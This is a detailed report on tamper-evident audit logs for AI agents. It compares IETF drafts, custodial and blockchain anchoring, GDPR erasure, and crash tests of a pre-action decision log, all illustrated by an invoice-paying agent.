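JCS is the canonicalization scheme, N is the record's position in the session, and "hex" means writing the bytes as hexadecimal text. The records form a hash chain, so if someone later changes "v7" to "v8" in the approval, the next record's `prev_hash` no longer matches.

Under this scheme, a record's hash is stored in the next record, so no hash protects the last record. That is normally the closing record, which contains a session hash computed from all the `prev_hash` values in the session. Someone could change its other fields, such as the record count, without breaking the chain.

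A larger weakness is that someone could delete a whole session, such as the one in which the agent paid the invoice, without breaking any hash. Every session starts a new chain, with an empty `prev_hash` in its first record, and session identifiers are random, so a reader can't spot a missing one from the numbering. Sharif recommends storing session hashes in a separate append-only system, which would expose the deletion if the same person can't edit both.

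Signatures are optional. If records are signed, anyone who wants to rewrite the chain also needs the private key, and the closing record is protected by its own signature. Revision 01 is inconsistent about whose key to use. Its steps for signing and verification use the agent's key, but its section on independent recording recommends that the gateway sign with its own key. A verifier that followed the steps literally would reject the gateway's valid signatures.

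According to Sharif, hashing a record takes about 0.01 milliseconds, converting it to canonical form takes about 0.1, and signing it takes one or two. A company that pays a few hundred invoices a day would not notice the delay. There is little reason to leave payment records unsigned, yet none of the six records in the draft's example of a £500 payment is signed.

### Records written before the action

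Under revision 00, a company could write its whole log after the fact. Developers who had implemented that revision pointed out that a "denied" entry written after the event is no evidence that any check stopped the action. Revision 01 therefore added a required field, `record_phase`, which shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action.

The draft now requires a record before the action for any decision to deny or escalate and for any refused delegation. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, the rule extends to every payment, delegation and other action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message or writing to a database. Each of these should produce two records. The first shows that the agent had permission, and the second shows what happened and refers back to the first. The invoice agent isn't high-risk, so the wholesaler could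 follow the draft and still log successful payments only afterward.

The field is a label that the recorder chooses, however, and the draft's own example illustrates how little a label proves. Before the £500 payment, the agent checks the payee against a sanctions list. The record of that check is marked as written before the call, but it also contains the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the call was over. This is surely a slip in drafting. Still, none of the eight checks that Sharif requires of a validating program would catch it. (A strict validator would reject the example for another reason, because its session identifier is not in the format that the draft requires.)

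For stronger evidence from outside, Revision 01 lets a record carry a token from a timestamping authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time. The token proves that the record existed by that time. If the bank's statement shows that the money left later, the reviewer knows, without trusting the wholesaler's clock, that the approval record came first. A token takes 50 to 200 milliseconds to obtain, and the draft recommends one only from L3 upward.

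Revision 01 doesn't require the first record to be safely on disk before the action starts, and it doesn't specify what the agent should do if the write fails. It also allows busy systems to compute hashes later in batches, as long as the order stays the same.

### Completeness statements and other changes

Revision 01 also added the denial codes, the rules on who writes the log, and protection against replayed requests. According to *No Decision Without a Record*, revision 11 adds signed completeness statements.

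Such a statement has some value. If a manager or a system signs that a log is complete and the bank statement then shows an unlogged payment, the company can't easily blame a technical fault. A signed statement doesn't prove that the log is complete, though, because omitting an action leaves every signature and checkpoint valid, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out. Another Internet-Draft, by K. Zhang, also acknowledges that examining the records alone can't reveal a missing one, according to *No Decision Without a Record*.

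The draft went from revision 01 to revision 11 in about three months, which is also a practical problem because records have a field for the agent's version but none for the format's version. A reader therefore cannot determine from a record which rules to apply. For example, a record that is valid under revision 00 is invalid under revision 01 because it lacks `record_phase`. A company that adopts the format now would benefit from writing the revision number into the first record of every session.

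The draft's legal mapping needs the most caution. Revision 01 appeared more than three weeks after the EU postponed the high-risk rules, but it still gives August 2026 as their starting date. It describes ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, as a standard on life cycle processes. Its compliance checklist takes the items that the Act requires only for remote biometric identification and applies them to agents in general. One of those items is the database a system compares faces against. The checklist matches it to the agent's identifier, software version and model name, which are unrelated. These errors don't affect the record format, but a company shouldn't cite the checklist as evidence that it complies.

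### Storing contents or only their hashes

Sharif allows the agent's inputs, outputs, tool-call arguments and reasoning to appear in the records only as hashes. A company that wants to keep the originals has to store them in a separate system with its own access controls, and each record's identifier links it to the originals.

Recording hashes instead of full content limits the spread of private data. Logs are copied to backups, monitoring tools and outside auditors, and each copy of a full log would include customers' letters and bank details. Hashes also take up little space. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields, so an agent that writes 10,000 records a day would produce at most about 7 gigabytes a year.

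The tradeoff is that a reviewer who has only the log can do little more than an integrity review. In the £500 example, the amount is readable only because it appears in a field for the action's estimated cost, which seems to be meant mainly for things like computing costs. The payee appears nowhere. The decision record does include a confidence of 0.97, a risk score of 0.12 and a count of two alternatives the agent considered. Sharif offers the confidence score, the count and a hash of the reasoning as support for explainability. But a reviewer can't tell from the log what the alternatives were, and the confidence score may just be a number the model produced.

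The hashes are much more useful if the originals survive elsewhere. An auditor can then hash the stored input, and an exact match confirms that it is what the agent received on Tuesday. The input hash covers everything the agent received for that action, so hashing only the suspicious email about the new bank account won't produce a match. The auditor needs the whole input, in the same order and encoding. The draft fixes a canonical form for the records but not for the inputs or tool arguments, so two programs could produce different hashes for the same arguments without any tampering.

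| What someone could learn | Hashes only | Hashes, with originals in a separate store | Full exchange in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an earlier entry has changed | Yes, from the chain | Yes, from the chain | Yes, if the record has a seal |
| Whether the payment exceeded the 3,000 euro limit | Only if another field holds the amount | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the agent had seen the email about the new account | No | Yes, while the store keeps the whole input | Yes |
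| What a thief who copies the log can read | Times, agents, tools and anything guessable | The same, if the store stays safe | Everything the agent read and wrote |

The thief can recover short, predictable contents from a content hash by hashing guesses until one matches. The draft states that nobody can reverse a content hash to recover the original data, but this holds only for contents that are hard to guess, such as a long letter. Suppose a tool call's arguments consist of a supplier and an amount, and the thief has a list of the wholesaler's 1,000 suppliers. There are 10 million possible amounts up to 100,000 euros, to the cent, which makes 10 billion combinations. A modern graphics card can hash that many in seconds.

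The draft's example shows this. Its hash of the agent's reasoning begins with the same 16 characters as the SHA-256 hash of the digit "1", and its hash of the sanctions check's arguments begins like the hash of an empty text. Both are obviously placeholders, but anyone who recognizes the hashes can tell what was hashed. Mixing a secret random value into the contents before hashing would prevent such guessing, but revision 01 doesn't require it.

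For a payment agent, the middle option looks best: hashes in the log and originals in a store that the reviewer can open. The template can then produce something that a reviewer can use:

> On 10 November 2026 at 09:14 UTC, the invoice agent approved Müller's invoice for 4,000 euros. The approval policy in force (version 7) let it approve up to 3,000 euros alone. The log contains no sign-off by a manager and no readable account of the agent's reasons. The stored invoice and purchase order match the hash recorded at the time.

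This version includes the facts, the rule and the gap between them, and it separates what the reviewer can confirm from what is missing. The third sentence needs careful wording because a sign-off may have happened by phone, so the log isn't enough to support the more natural "The agent didn't ask a manager."

### Recording the conversation itself

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another Internet-Draft, takes the opposite approach. Its format captures the exchange, including the messages and session information. Records can be encoded in JSON or in CBOR, a more compact binary format. The draft's stated aim is to show that recorded behavior truthfully represents what the agent did.

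A record like this suits a reasonableness review much better. The reviewer could read the email about the new bank account, see that it arrived before the approval, and see whether the agent mentioned it. However, the log now contains the supplier's correspondence, which Sharif wanted to avoid. A compliance reviewer with 50,000 invoices to check would also work more slowly, because a conversation has no field for the rule applied and the rule may never come up in the messages.

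A company could use both formats, running its routine checks on short records like Sharif's and keeping the conversations in the separate store for the few cases when someone asks why an agent made a decision.

### The standing of the drafts

None of these documents is binding. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each one expires after six months unless the author replaces it. The February version of the conversation format expired on 29 August 2026. Sharif's draft is marked "Standards Track", which reflects the author's intention, but the IETF lists revision 00 as an individual document, outside any of the streams that lead to publication. Sharif also requests official registries of action types and outcomes, and until those exist nobody can settle whether a new action type is valid.

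So when a vendor advertises that its logs follow an IETF draft, this means they follow one author's text at some revision. Two companies can still agree by contract to use the format, and the contract should name the revision.

*No Decision Without a Record* lists several individual drafts that compete with Sharif's, covering agent records and the controls around them. One, by S. Gilda, records whether the software that allows or refuses a call could evaluate its inputs. This would help a reviewer distinguish a refusal under a spending limit from a refusal because the policy service was down.

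The IETF has begun to consider whether to take up the subject itself. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session on it. The request was motivated by agents that act for users across several services and organizations, where no single company's log records everything that happened. An accompanying draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), reached its second version in September and is also an individual document.

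The session took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14 to 20 November. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page describes as an initial discussion of a topic. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, 30 of them for open discussion of the scope and a draft working group charter. It also included the difference between logging and auditing, and three use cases, including an enterprise setting up cloud services. Presentations of particular solutions were excluded, so Sharif's format was not up for a decision.

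Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, comments that much of the meeting's discussion of AI agents covered old problems, such as delegation and accountability, that standards bodies have worked on for decades. AUDIT was not yet a working group at the end of November. If the IETF forms one, its members will still have to choose or write a record format, and they may not choose Sharif's.

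## Records held by an independent custodian

A common format doesn't stop a company from rewriting its own log if the company holds the only copy. One remedy is to send each record to an outside party as soon as the software writes it. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF design for doing this. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the general design, in which a company signs a statement and registers it in a log that others can check. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the design to AI agents.

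Emirdag's draft divides the work among three parties. The operator runs the agent and signs its records. The custodian keeps those records in an append-only log and must have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. The relying party, such as an auditor, a regulator or an insurer, checks a record later and must be able to do so without the operator's help.

The operator has to produce exactly one record for each "material action". An action is material if it moves money, makes or changes a contract, involves regulated data, affects someone's rights or interests, or commits an outside system to something that is hard to undo. The wholesaler's payment to Müller qualifies, but reading Müller's email beforehand probably doesn't, so the email may be recorded only as part of a hash of the agent's input.

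### One payment, from signature to receipt

Suppose the invoice agent pays Müller's 4,000-euro invoice at 09:14 on 10 November. When the payment completes, the wholesaler's software creates a record of the action's type and outcome, the agent's identity and version, any policies that applied, and hashes of the input, the output and each tool call. Readable summaries are optional. As in Sharif's format, no required field holds the amount.

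The software puts the record into canonical form and hashes it to get the content hash. It then links the record to the one before:

`chain_hash = SHA-256(content_hash ‖ previous chain_hash ‖ time ‖ agent ID)`

These values go into a header, along with a sequence number, in this case 41. A checker can use the header to verify the order of the records without seeing their contents. Finally, the software signs the header and the record together, using a key that the wholesaler has already registered with the custodian and has to replace at least once a year.

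The custodian runs several checks before it accepts the record. The signature has to match the registered key, and the record has to follow the format. The action can't be dated after the software captured it, and no more than 300 seconds can pass between capture and submission. The previous hash has to match record 40, the last one the custodian accepted, and the new record has to be number 41. For payments, credit decisions and regulated data, the software must also have redacted at least one field. The custodian doesn't check whether the payment was allowed, so if the record passes these checks, the custodian accepts it even when the payment exceeds the 3,000 euro limit.

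If the custodian accepts the record, it returns a receipt signed with its own key. The receipt contains the record's identifier, chain hash and sequence number, the time of acceptance, and the custodian's name. The wholesaler in effect gets a checkpoint for every record.

An auditor checking a record months later recomputes its content hash and chain hash, verifies the operator's signature, and confirms that the sequence number is one higher than the previous record's.

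None of these four steps involves the custodian, so a company that rewrote its entire chain and signed it again would pass them all. The auditor also needs to verify the custodian's signature on the receipt and compare the receipt's chain hash and sequence number with those in the record. Emirdag surely intends these checks, since he calls the receipt the main thing to present in an audit, but a programmer who implemented only the four steps would omit them. The second step has a similar gap, because it takes the previous hash from the record's own header without comparing it with the previous record.

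The receipt gives a weaker guarantee than a Merkle proof, although Emirdag describes the two guarantees as the same. A Merkle proof connects a record to a root that other people can also hold. With this receipt, the auditor must either trust the custodian's signature or obtain the header of every later record.

### Frauds that custody exposes, and frauds it misses

If the wholesaler edits record 41 after the custodian has accepted it, the record's hash no longer matches the receipt. Deleting the record leaves a gap in the numbering, and the custodian can detect records missing from the end of the log because it knows the latest number. The custodian can't change records undetected either, because it doesn't have the wholesaler's signing key and anyone who kept an earlier receipt could show the discrepancy.

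Backdating is harder to catch. The 300-second limit runs from the capture, and the operator's software supplies that time. On Friday the wholesaler could write a record of Tuesday's payment, give Friday as the capture time, and pass every check. The receipt would still show that the custodian accepted the record on Friday, so an auditor should ask about any long gap between action and acceptance. (The record has its own field for the acceptance time, but the custodian can't fill it in without breaking the operator's signature.)

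The same limit can hurt an honest company. If its connection to the custodian fails for ten minutes, the oldest waiting records will arrive too late, and the custodian has to reject them.

The biggest weakness concerns records that the operator never submits. Emirdag argues that a missing sequence number would reveal suppression even if someone had taken over the recording software, but this works only if the record received a number before it disappeared. If the software never creates a record for the payment to Müller, the next payment becomes number 41 and the custodian sees an unbroken series. The draft also allows the custodian to assign numbers on acceptance, in which case an unsent record never leaves a gap. Because each agent has its own chain and the operator assigns the agents' identifiers, the wholesaler could also run a second agent unknown to the custodian. The bank statement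 would show the payment in all these cases.

Custody doesn't make a record true, either. The operator can sign a false account of a payment, and the custodian will preserve it unchanged. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), a competing draft, partly addresses this by separating the claim that a physical effect occurred from the other claims a receipt might support. Emirdag's format also records actions only once they are over and has no outcome for a refusal. IETF's *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026), a July draft that builds on Emirdag's, adds signed permits and matching records that close them.

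If the operator and the custodian collude, they can invent, change or suppress records without a relying party noticing. Emirdag calls this the fundamental limit of any two-party system and treats the guarantees as void if one company fills both roles. A milder conflict of interest is more likely. The draft has no rule about who pays the custodian, and if the operator does, the custodian has a reason to please it. Another individual draft at the IETF assumes that the log's keeper can't be trusted, and has an independent witness countersign the log's checkpoints and publish the countersignatures elsewhere. That seems the safer assumption, though it means finding one more party.

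### A log that comes with its own verifier

A company can also package its log so that the recipient needs no custodian. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, defines a compressed archive of five files: the log, a description of the session, a signature, the public key, and a short Python program that checks the rest offline. The recipient unpacks the archive and runs the program. If everything matches, it prints "VERIFIED: This session proof is intact and unmodified."

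That line means little when the signer is the party under audit. The wholesaler could edit its log in November, rebuild the hashes, sign the result and send the bundle to its auditor in December. The signature proves only that the bundle's maker held the private key matching the enclosed public key, and the wholesaler chose both. Stone acknowledges that a party in control of its own logging can fabricate a consistent chain from the start, and that the times in the log are the signer's own claims. The signature is also optional. The wholesaler supplies the checking program too, and could send one that always prints "VERIFIED". Stone offers a separate verifier for companies that forbid bundled scripts, and every auditor should use it.

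In AIVS, the signature doesn't fully protect the bundle even from people other than the signer. Each row's hash covers the row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, time and previous hash, but not the inputs or outputs. The cost field records the cost of the action itself in cents, which is zero for a free action, so the amount of a payment would normally appear only in the inputs. Anyone who receives the bundle can change 4,000 to 2,900 there, and every hash and signature will still verify.

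Stone chose this so that companies could shorten outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. Hashing the shortened, redacted version would also have allowed that. The draft also recommends storing any JavaScript an agent runs, along with a hash of the code, as cryptographic proof of what ran. But the code and its hash are both stored in the unprotected inputs, so someone editing the log can replace them together.

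The two verification procedures, as Stone wrote them, have a further gap. One recomputes the row hashes, and the other checks the signature on an overall hash stored in the signature file. Neither compares that overall hash with the rows, so someone could replace the whole log, keep the old signature and pass both checks. Stone's own program may well make the comparison, but a program that follows the text might not.

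A bundle is much better evidence if the company sends it out promptly. If the auditor received the archive on Tuesday evening and kept a hash of the whole file, that hash covers the inputs and outputs as well. Stone also suggests registering bundles with a SCITT log, which would likewise make later changes detectable.

### Proving when a log existed

A token from a timestamping authority, like those in Sharif's draft, can also show that a log existed by a certain time, without the authority seeing the records. *AERF × AIUC-1* (2026), which describes a competing receipt format, requires these timestamps in production but acknowledges that the format can't stop an issuer from signing false statements.

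Timestamps also don't stop a company from keeping two versions of its log, because it can get timestamp tokens for both. A custodian that accepts only one record for each record number would prevent this.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a proxy that stands between an agent and its tools. A manager signs a mandate, for example one that lets the invoice agent pay up to 3,000 euros alone, and the proxy allows each call, refuses it or holds it for a person. It logs every decision in a hash chain and has the checkpoints timestamped. If the timestamp comes from a "qualified" provider under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identity and trust services, anyone who disputes the checkpoint in court has to overcome a presumption of its integrity.

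The presumption applies to whatever the provider stamped, so if the wholesaler removes a record before the checkpoint, the shortened log gets the same legal standing as a complete one. Racioppi concedes that preventing this requires shorter intervals or a second signer. Every call is supposed to pass through the proxy because the tool servers accept connections only from it, but a company that runs those servers can open another route. *Mandato* has no measurements yet. Racioppi plans to test whether the proxy's delay stays within 5% of the median tool's running time for 95% of automatic decisions. The link to qualified providers is still only planned.

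Companies that can't agree on an authority can use a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder groups events into batches and sends a 32-byte summary of each batch to a small program on the blockchain, which stores it with the sender's identity, the batch number and the time. If the same sender submits two summaries for one batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehavior. This depends on everyone knowing which identity is the company's, because a company with two identities could keep two histories.

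Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by splitting a synthetic log into two versions at ten different points. Their checks detected all ten splits with the blockchain but none without it, because each version was consistent on its own. The tests are small and don't compare the blockchain with a timestamping authority, so they are evidence that anchoring works but not that it works better than cheaper methods.

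The cost depends heavily on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured on a test network how much processing each submission needs, then projected the fees from assumed prices. Their price of $2.30 per 100,000 events is for a network built on top of Ethereum, and the same batches would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. An agent that writes 10,000 records a day would incur daily fees of 23 cents on the first network or $689 on the main one.

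These figures assume one event per second, so a batch closes every 100 seconds. An invoice agent that writes 300 records a day would fill a batch only every eight hours, and until then someone could rewrite the records unnoticed. A company like the wholesaler would do better to anchor at fixed time intervals. Anchoring once a minute would take 1,440 submissions a day and cost about $3.30 a day on the cheaper network at the same prices. The design is fail-open, so if the blockchain is unreachable, the agent keeps working and the unprotected period grows.

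| Method | Whom the auditor relies on | Exposes a second version of the log? | Reported cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCITT custodian | The custodian | Yes, if the custodian is honest | None reported |
| Ordinary timestamp | The authority | No | 50 to 200 milliseconds per token (Sharif's estimate) |
| Qualified timestamp | A qualified provider | No | None reported |
| Public blockchain | The network, and the identity the company published | Yes, if the company uses only one identity | $2.30 or $6,885 per 100,000 events |

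For a wholesaler with a regular auditor, timestamping each checkpoint and sending the auditor a copy would provide most of the tamper evidence needed. A blockchain makes more sense when the parties don't know each other.

### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

All of these designs make records hard to remove, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have a company delete personal data about them. There are exceptions, such as records the company must keep by law. If Müller is a sole trader, the name and bank account on the invoice are personal data.

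Emirdag's draft doesn't resolve this conflict. It forbids the custodian from deleting or modifying any record it has accepted, but leaves erasure to the custodian as an operational matter. A custodian that holds Müller's account number can't erase it without violating the ban on deletion. The only solution is to keep such data from reaching the custodian.

The draft uses a redaction receipt for this. Before signing, the software removes a field, such as the account number, and records which field it was, a hash of the original value, the policy under which it was removed, and the time. If the wholesaler later gives an auditor the account number, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash.

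However, a thief could recover the number from its hash by guessing, because a German account number has at most ten digits. Emirdag also claims that redaction keeps raw personal data out of signed payment records, but the custodian checks only that the software redacted at least one field. A record with the amount removed and Müller's name still in the summary would pass this check.

Automatic redaction has its own blind spots. halo-record, an open-source logging package by Brian Kuan, hashes the arguments of each call and keeps a redacted summary. Its project page, *halo-record*, promises that secrets and personal data stay out "by construction". According to Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, the redaction works by matching common formats, which would probably miss a mention of someone's illness in an email. AIVS requires redaction only for inputs whose labels contain terms such as "password",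 "token" or "key". An account number labeled "iban" would stay in the log. (Because AIVS leaves inputs out of its hashes, the company could at least delete the number later without breaking the chain. It could also change it.)

Racioppi proposes hash commitments, which put a hash of a sensitive value in the log and let the company reveal the value later. If the hash also covers a secret random number, nobody can practically connect it to Müller once that number and the value are destroyed. *Mandato* doesn't specify a random number, so an implementer would have to add one.

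The third approach, which *aiAuthZ* also takes, is to delete the content and keep its hash. The Agent Flight Recorder stores the encrypted contents separately from the sealed records. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the company destroy the encryption key rather than delete the encrypted file, because copies of the file may survive in backups.

Their key scheme makes that difficult. Each event's key comes from a batch key, and each batch key comes from one master secret. This lets an auditor open three events without being able to open the rest. But deleting Müller's event key doesn't erase the record while the batch key exists, because the software can recompute the event key. Bindschaedler and colleagues point this out and call for destroying or replacing the batch key. Under their formula, however, the software can also recompute the batch key from the master secret. To erase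 one invoice for good, the company would have to replace the master secret and re-encrypt everything else. A separate random key for each record would be easier to erase, but the company would have to store many more keys.

Even a successful deletion leaves information behind. Emirdag warns that the header alone shows which agent acted, when and how often. If an agent serves a single person, that may be a record of the person's habits. It is unsettled whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, and Bindschaedler and colleagues make no legal claim for it. The summary on the blockchain poses the least risk because it covers a whole batch and contains no event data.

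Deletion also removes evidence. Once Müller's invoice is deleted, an integrity review can still pass, but nobody can judge whether the agent should have noticed the new bank account. A company could use a privacy request as a pretext for deleting an embarrassing record. It would be sensible to log each deletion, recording which record was deleted, why, and who approved it, without repeating the personal data.

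### Adoption so far

The SCITT specification is well established. The IETF published the architecture as a Proposed Standard in June 2026, and IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists the accompanying programming interfaces as awaiting publication. The agent versions are much less settled. Emirdag's individual draft, from April, has an expiry date of 15 October and leaves formal registration of its hash chain to a later revision. A rival draft, Mih's *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (2026), reached revision 06 on 24 November. A company that chose either draft today might have to convert its records later.

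halo-record is already usable software. Its witness holds only the number of records and the latest hash, and Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness as a paid service. The project page presents this as the way to prove completeness, though no witness of this kind can detect a record that nobody wrote. Kuan told Zorz in August that it was early and that adopters were "mostly engineers and security researchers kicking the tires".

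Kuan expects demand to come from insurers and from standards like AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, which he said now requires tamper-evident logging. But the standard's April text, as copied in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, requires only logging and lists tamper-evident logs as a supplemental measure that a company "may include". A company could meet even the supplemental item without an outside custodian, because a screenshot of write-once storage settings can count as evidence. The item had a new number by May, according to *AERF × AIUC-1*, so a later revision may have made it stricter.

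Other security bodies have taken similar steps. In March 2026 OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, accepted a proposal by mattijsmoens (2026), *Add cryptographic hash chaining as tamper evidence option for C9.4.3*, to recognize hash chains in its AI security standard. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to its public registry of providers, so buyers can look up which providers hold the certificate. Under the April text, however, buyers can't tell from the certificate alone whether an agent's logs are tamper-evident.

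## A test of whether records survive system failures

An outside custodian can protect only the records that reach it. A record can be lost before then without any tampering, for example if a database crashes just after an agent gets permission to make a payment. In the November 2026 paper *No Decision Without a Record*, Animesh Shaw measures whether a decision log stays complete when the systems it depends on fail.

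### A service that records before it answers

Shaw tested Oathpost, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. If the wholesaler used Oathpost and the invoice agent tried to pay Müller, a client library around the payment tool would first send the call to Oathpost's decision service. The service would check the call against the company's policy, budgets and approvals, and return "allow", "deny" or "a person must approve".

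The service builds its answer only after it has added the decision to the customer's hash chain in a PostgreSQL database and the database has confirmed that the record is on disk. If any step fails, including the write, the client gets error 503 ("service unavailable") and no decision. A crash after the answer therefore can't erase the record, provided that the record was actually on disk when the database confirmed it.

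If the client gets no decision, its fail mode determines whether the call runs. A fail-closed client refuses the call, while a fail-open client lets it run after writing a gap marker to a file on its own machine, noting that the call ran without a decision. Oathpost's default is fail-open, so if a company keeps the default, payments could go through during an outage without a decision. Shaw advises fail-closed for any agent whose policy the company wants to enforce, and claims the full guarantee only for agents with that setting.

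### Five properties and an outside checker

Shaw breaks completeness into five properties:

- Every decision a client received has exactly one record, with the same outcome.
- No request has more than one decision record.
- Every decision record belongs to a request that a client actually sent.
- The chain verifies, with unbroken numbering and correct hashes.
- Clients kept to their fail mode. A fail-closed call ran only after a recorded "allow", and a fail-open call that ran left a decision record or a gap marker.

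Recomputing the hashes tests only the fourth property, because a chain that has lost its newest records still verifies. Shaw therefore puts the checker on the client's side. Each request carries a unique number, which the service copies into its record, and the client keeps a list of the requests it sent and the answers it received. After each test, Shaw stops the decision service so that it can't write more records, and the checker compares the client's list with the chain, request by request.

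The client's list works like a record kept by a second writer, though one person ran both sides in these tests. The checker compares only request numbers and outcomes, so it would miss a false detail that the logging software wrote elsewhere in a record.

### Thirteen kinds of failure

In each run, clients sent about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. Shaw caused a fault 20 seconds in and repaired it 20 seconds later, except for the decision service, which crashed and restarted three times per run. There were five runs for each of the 13 kinds of fault and five with no fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests.

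| What failed | Kinds of fault | Requests | Decisions received | Recorded, but no answer arrived | Answered after more than 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11,139 | 11,139 | 0 | 0 |
| Database stopped, crashed or frozen | 3 | 33,417 | 25,218 | 31 | 595 |
| Network to the database cut | 2 | 22,278 | 17,047 | 47 | 371 |
| Database slow | 2 | 22,278 | 17,137 | 205 | 567 |
| Storage full | 1 | 11,139 | 9,303 | 0 | 0 |
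| Decision service crashed | 1 | 11,139 | 9,555 | 4 | 833 |
| Policy engine crashed or frozen | 2 | 22,278 | 16,716 | 0 | 0 |
| Cache crashed or frozen | 2 | 22,278 | 18,997 | 0 | 2,182 |
| Total | 13 | 155,946 | 125,112 | 287 | 4,548 |

The checker found a record for each of the 125,112 decisions that clients received. It found no duplicates and no records without a request, and all 70 chains passed verification. Clients got error 503 for 29,166 requests and no answer for 1,668.

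The test with full storage shows how the rule works. Shaw left the log 512 kilobytes of free space. The service kept making decisions for a few seconds until the space ran out, then refused every request. When there was space again, it resumed within a second.

The tests found no losses among 125,112 decisions, but only decisions made within a fraction of a second of a failure were in real danger. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of failures, which was five for each kind of fault, or 15 for crashes of the decision service. These tests could easily have missed a loss that happens in one crash out of 50.

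### A control that did lose records

Because a checker that never finds a problem may not work, Shaw repeated the database crash five times with asynchronous commit, which lets the database confirm a write before it reaches the disk. The checker found seven missing decisions, at least one in each run. In each case, the client had received an answer with a record number, but that record didn't exist after the restart. All five chains still passed verification. If one of the missing decisions had approved the payment to Müller, the money would have gone out and the log would have shown neither the approval nor a gap.

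This control tested only the search for missing decisions. Shaw didn't plant duplicates or invented records to see whether the checker would catch those.

Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit*, a copy of a page from the PostgreSQL manual, warns against using asynchronous commit when a client will act outside the database on the assumption that a record will last. Its example is a bank recording that a machine has dispensed cash. An agent's log is similar, because the agent acts on the database's reply. But an engineer could easily classify the log as event logging, for which the same passage accepts asynchronous commit.

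Switching to a backup copy can lose records too. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that, like Oathpost, saves its decision before an action goes ahead. Over 72 hours, Arslan killed and restarted the log writer 81,033 times without damaging the log. In a separate drill, Arslan killed the main log process and switched to its copy, and one confirmed write in 40 disappeared, presumably because it hadn't reached the copy yet. The remaining log still passed verification. A company that wants its records to survive the loss of a machine therefore has to wait for each record to reach the copy as well as the disk, which takes longer.

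Shaw also assumes an honest operator. In the exported logs, up to several hundred of the newest records at a time had no checkpoint yet, so an administrator could have deleted them unnoticed. A call that bypasses the decision service also leaves no record, and the tests assume that no such calls exist.

### Recorded doesn't mean carried out

In 287 cases the chain contains a decision that never reached the client. The service saved the record, but then it crashed, the connection failed or the client timed out. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of the total, arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time Oathpost's client library would have timed out.

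A fail-closed client that gives up doesn't make the payment, but the chain may still contain an "allow" for it. An auditor who added up the "allow" records would count payments that never happened. A fail-open client would make the payment and write a gap marker, so the records would contain both a decision and a note that no decision was made.

The main tests only sent requests and recorded the answers, so Shaw also ran 17,810 calls through the real client library, crashing the database, the decision service or the cache in most of the runs. Every fail-closed call that ran had a recorded "allow", and every fail-open call that ran left a decision record or a gap marker. But 65 fail-open calls, all in runs with a cache crash, left both, so adding up decision records and gap markers would count those calls twice.

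Shaw proposes two repairs but hasn't tested either. The client could send its deadline with each request, so that the service refuses the request once that time has passed, and each gap marker could identify the decision that the client stopped waiting for. Some uncertainty will remain, because a failure can always occur between saving a record and delivering an answer.

One request in the main tests received a 503 error even though its record had survived the database crash. Shaw concludes from the code that a retry would have created a second record for the same call.

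The surest way to find out whether an action happened is to check the system it was meant to change. Xu (2026) tested this in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* with agent software that updates alerts, tickets and case records in a test database. Xu crashed the software after an update took effect but before the software recorded it as finished. After restarting, the software resolved all 100 cases when it could query the database and none when it couldn't.

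Simpler versions without protection against repeats carried out the action more than once in 117 of 200 trials. For the wholesaler, that could mean paying Müller twice. An invoice agent should therefore attach a unique number to each payment and ask the bank about that number before retrying. This works only if the bank stores and checks the numbers.

### What the guarantee costs

Oathpost saves one record at a time for each customer, because each hash depends on the previous one. It locks the end of the customer's chain, computes the new hash, saves the record and releases the lock. This takes about 13 milliseconds, which limits one customer to about 77 records a second, however many agents that customer runs.

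The full service handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, with 99 out of 100 answers arriving within half a second. That is about 3,500 a minute, far more than an invoice agent needs, but a company with a thousand busy agents could reach it. Four customers, each with its own copy of the service, got about three times as many decisions in total, because their chains don't wait for each other. All figures come from one Windows laptop that was also in ordinary use, and the five measurements behind the median ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions a second.

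Waiting for the disk takes only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Shaw estimates that messages between the service and the database take another 4.5, and preparing the record probably takes the rest. Asynchronous commit, the setting that lost seven decisions, saved almost no time on this laptop, with a median of 59.6 decisions a second. Distance from the database slows the service far more. When Shaw added a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction, the service delivered about one decision a second, against 30 requests.

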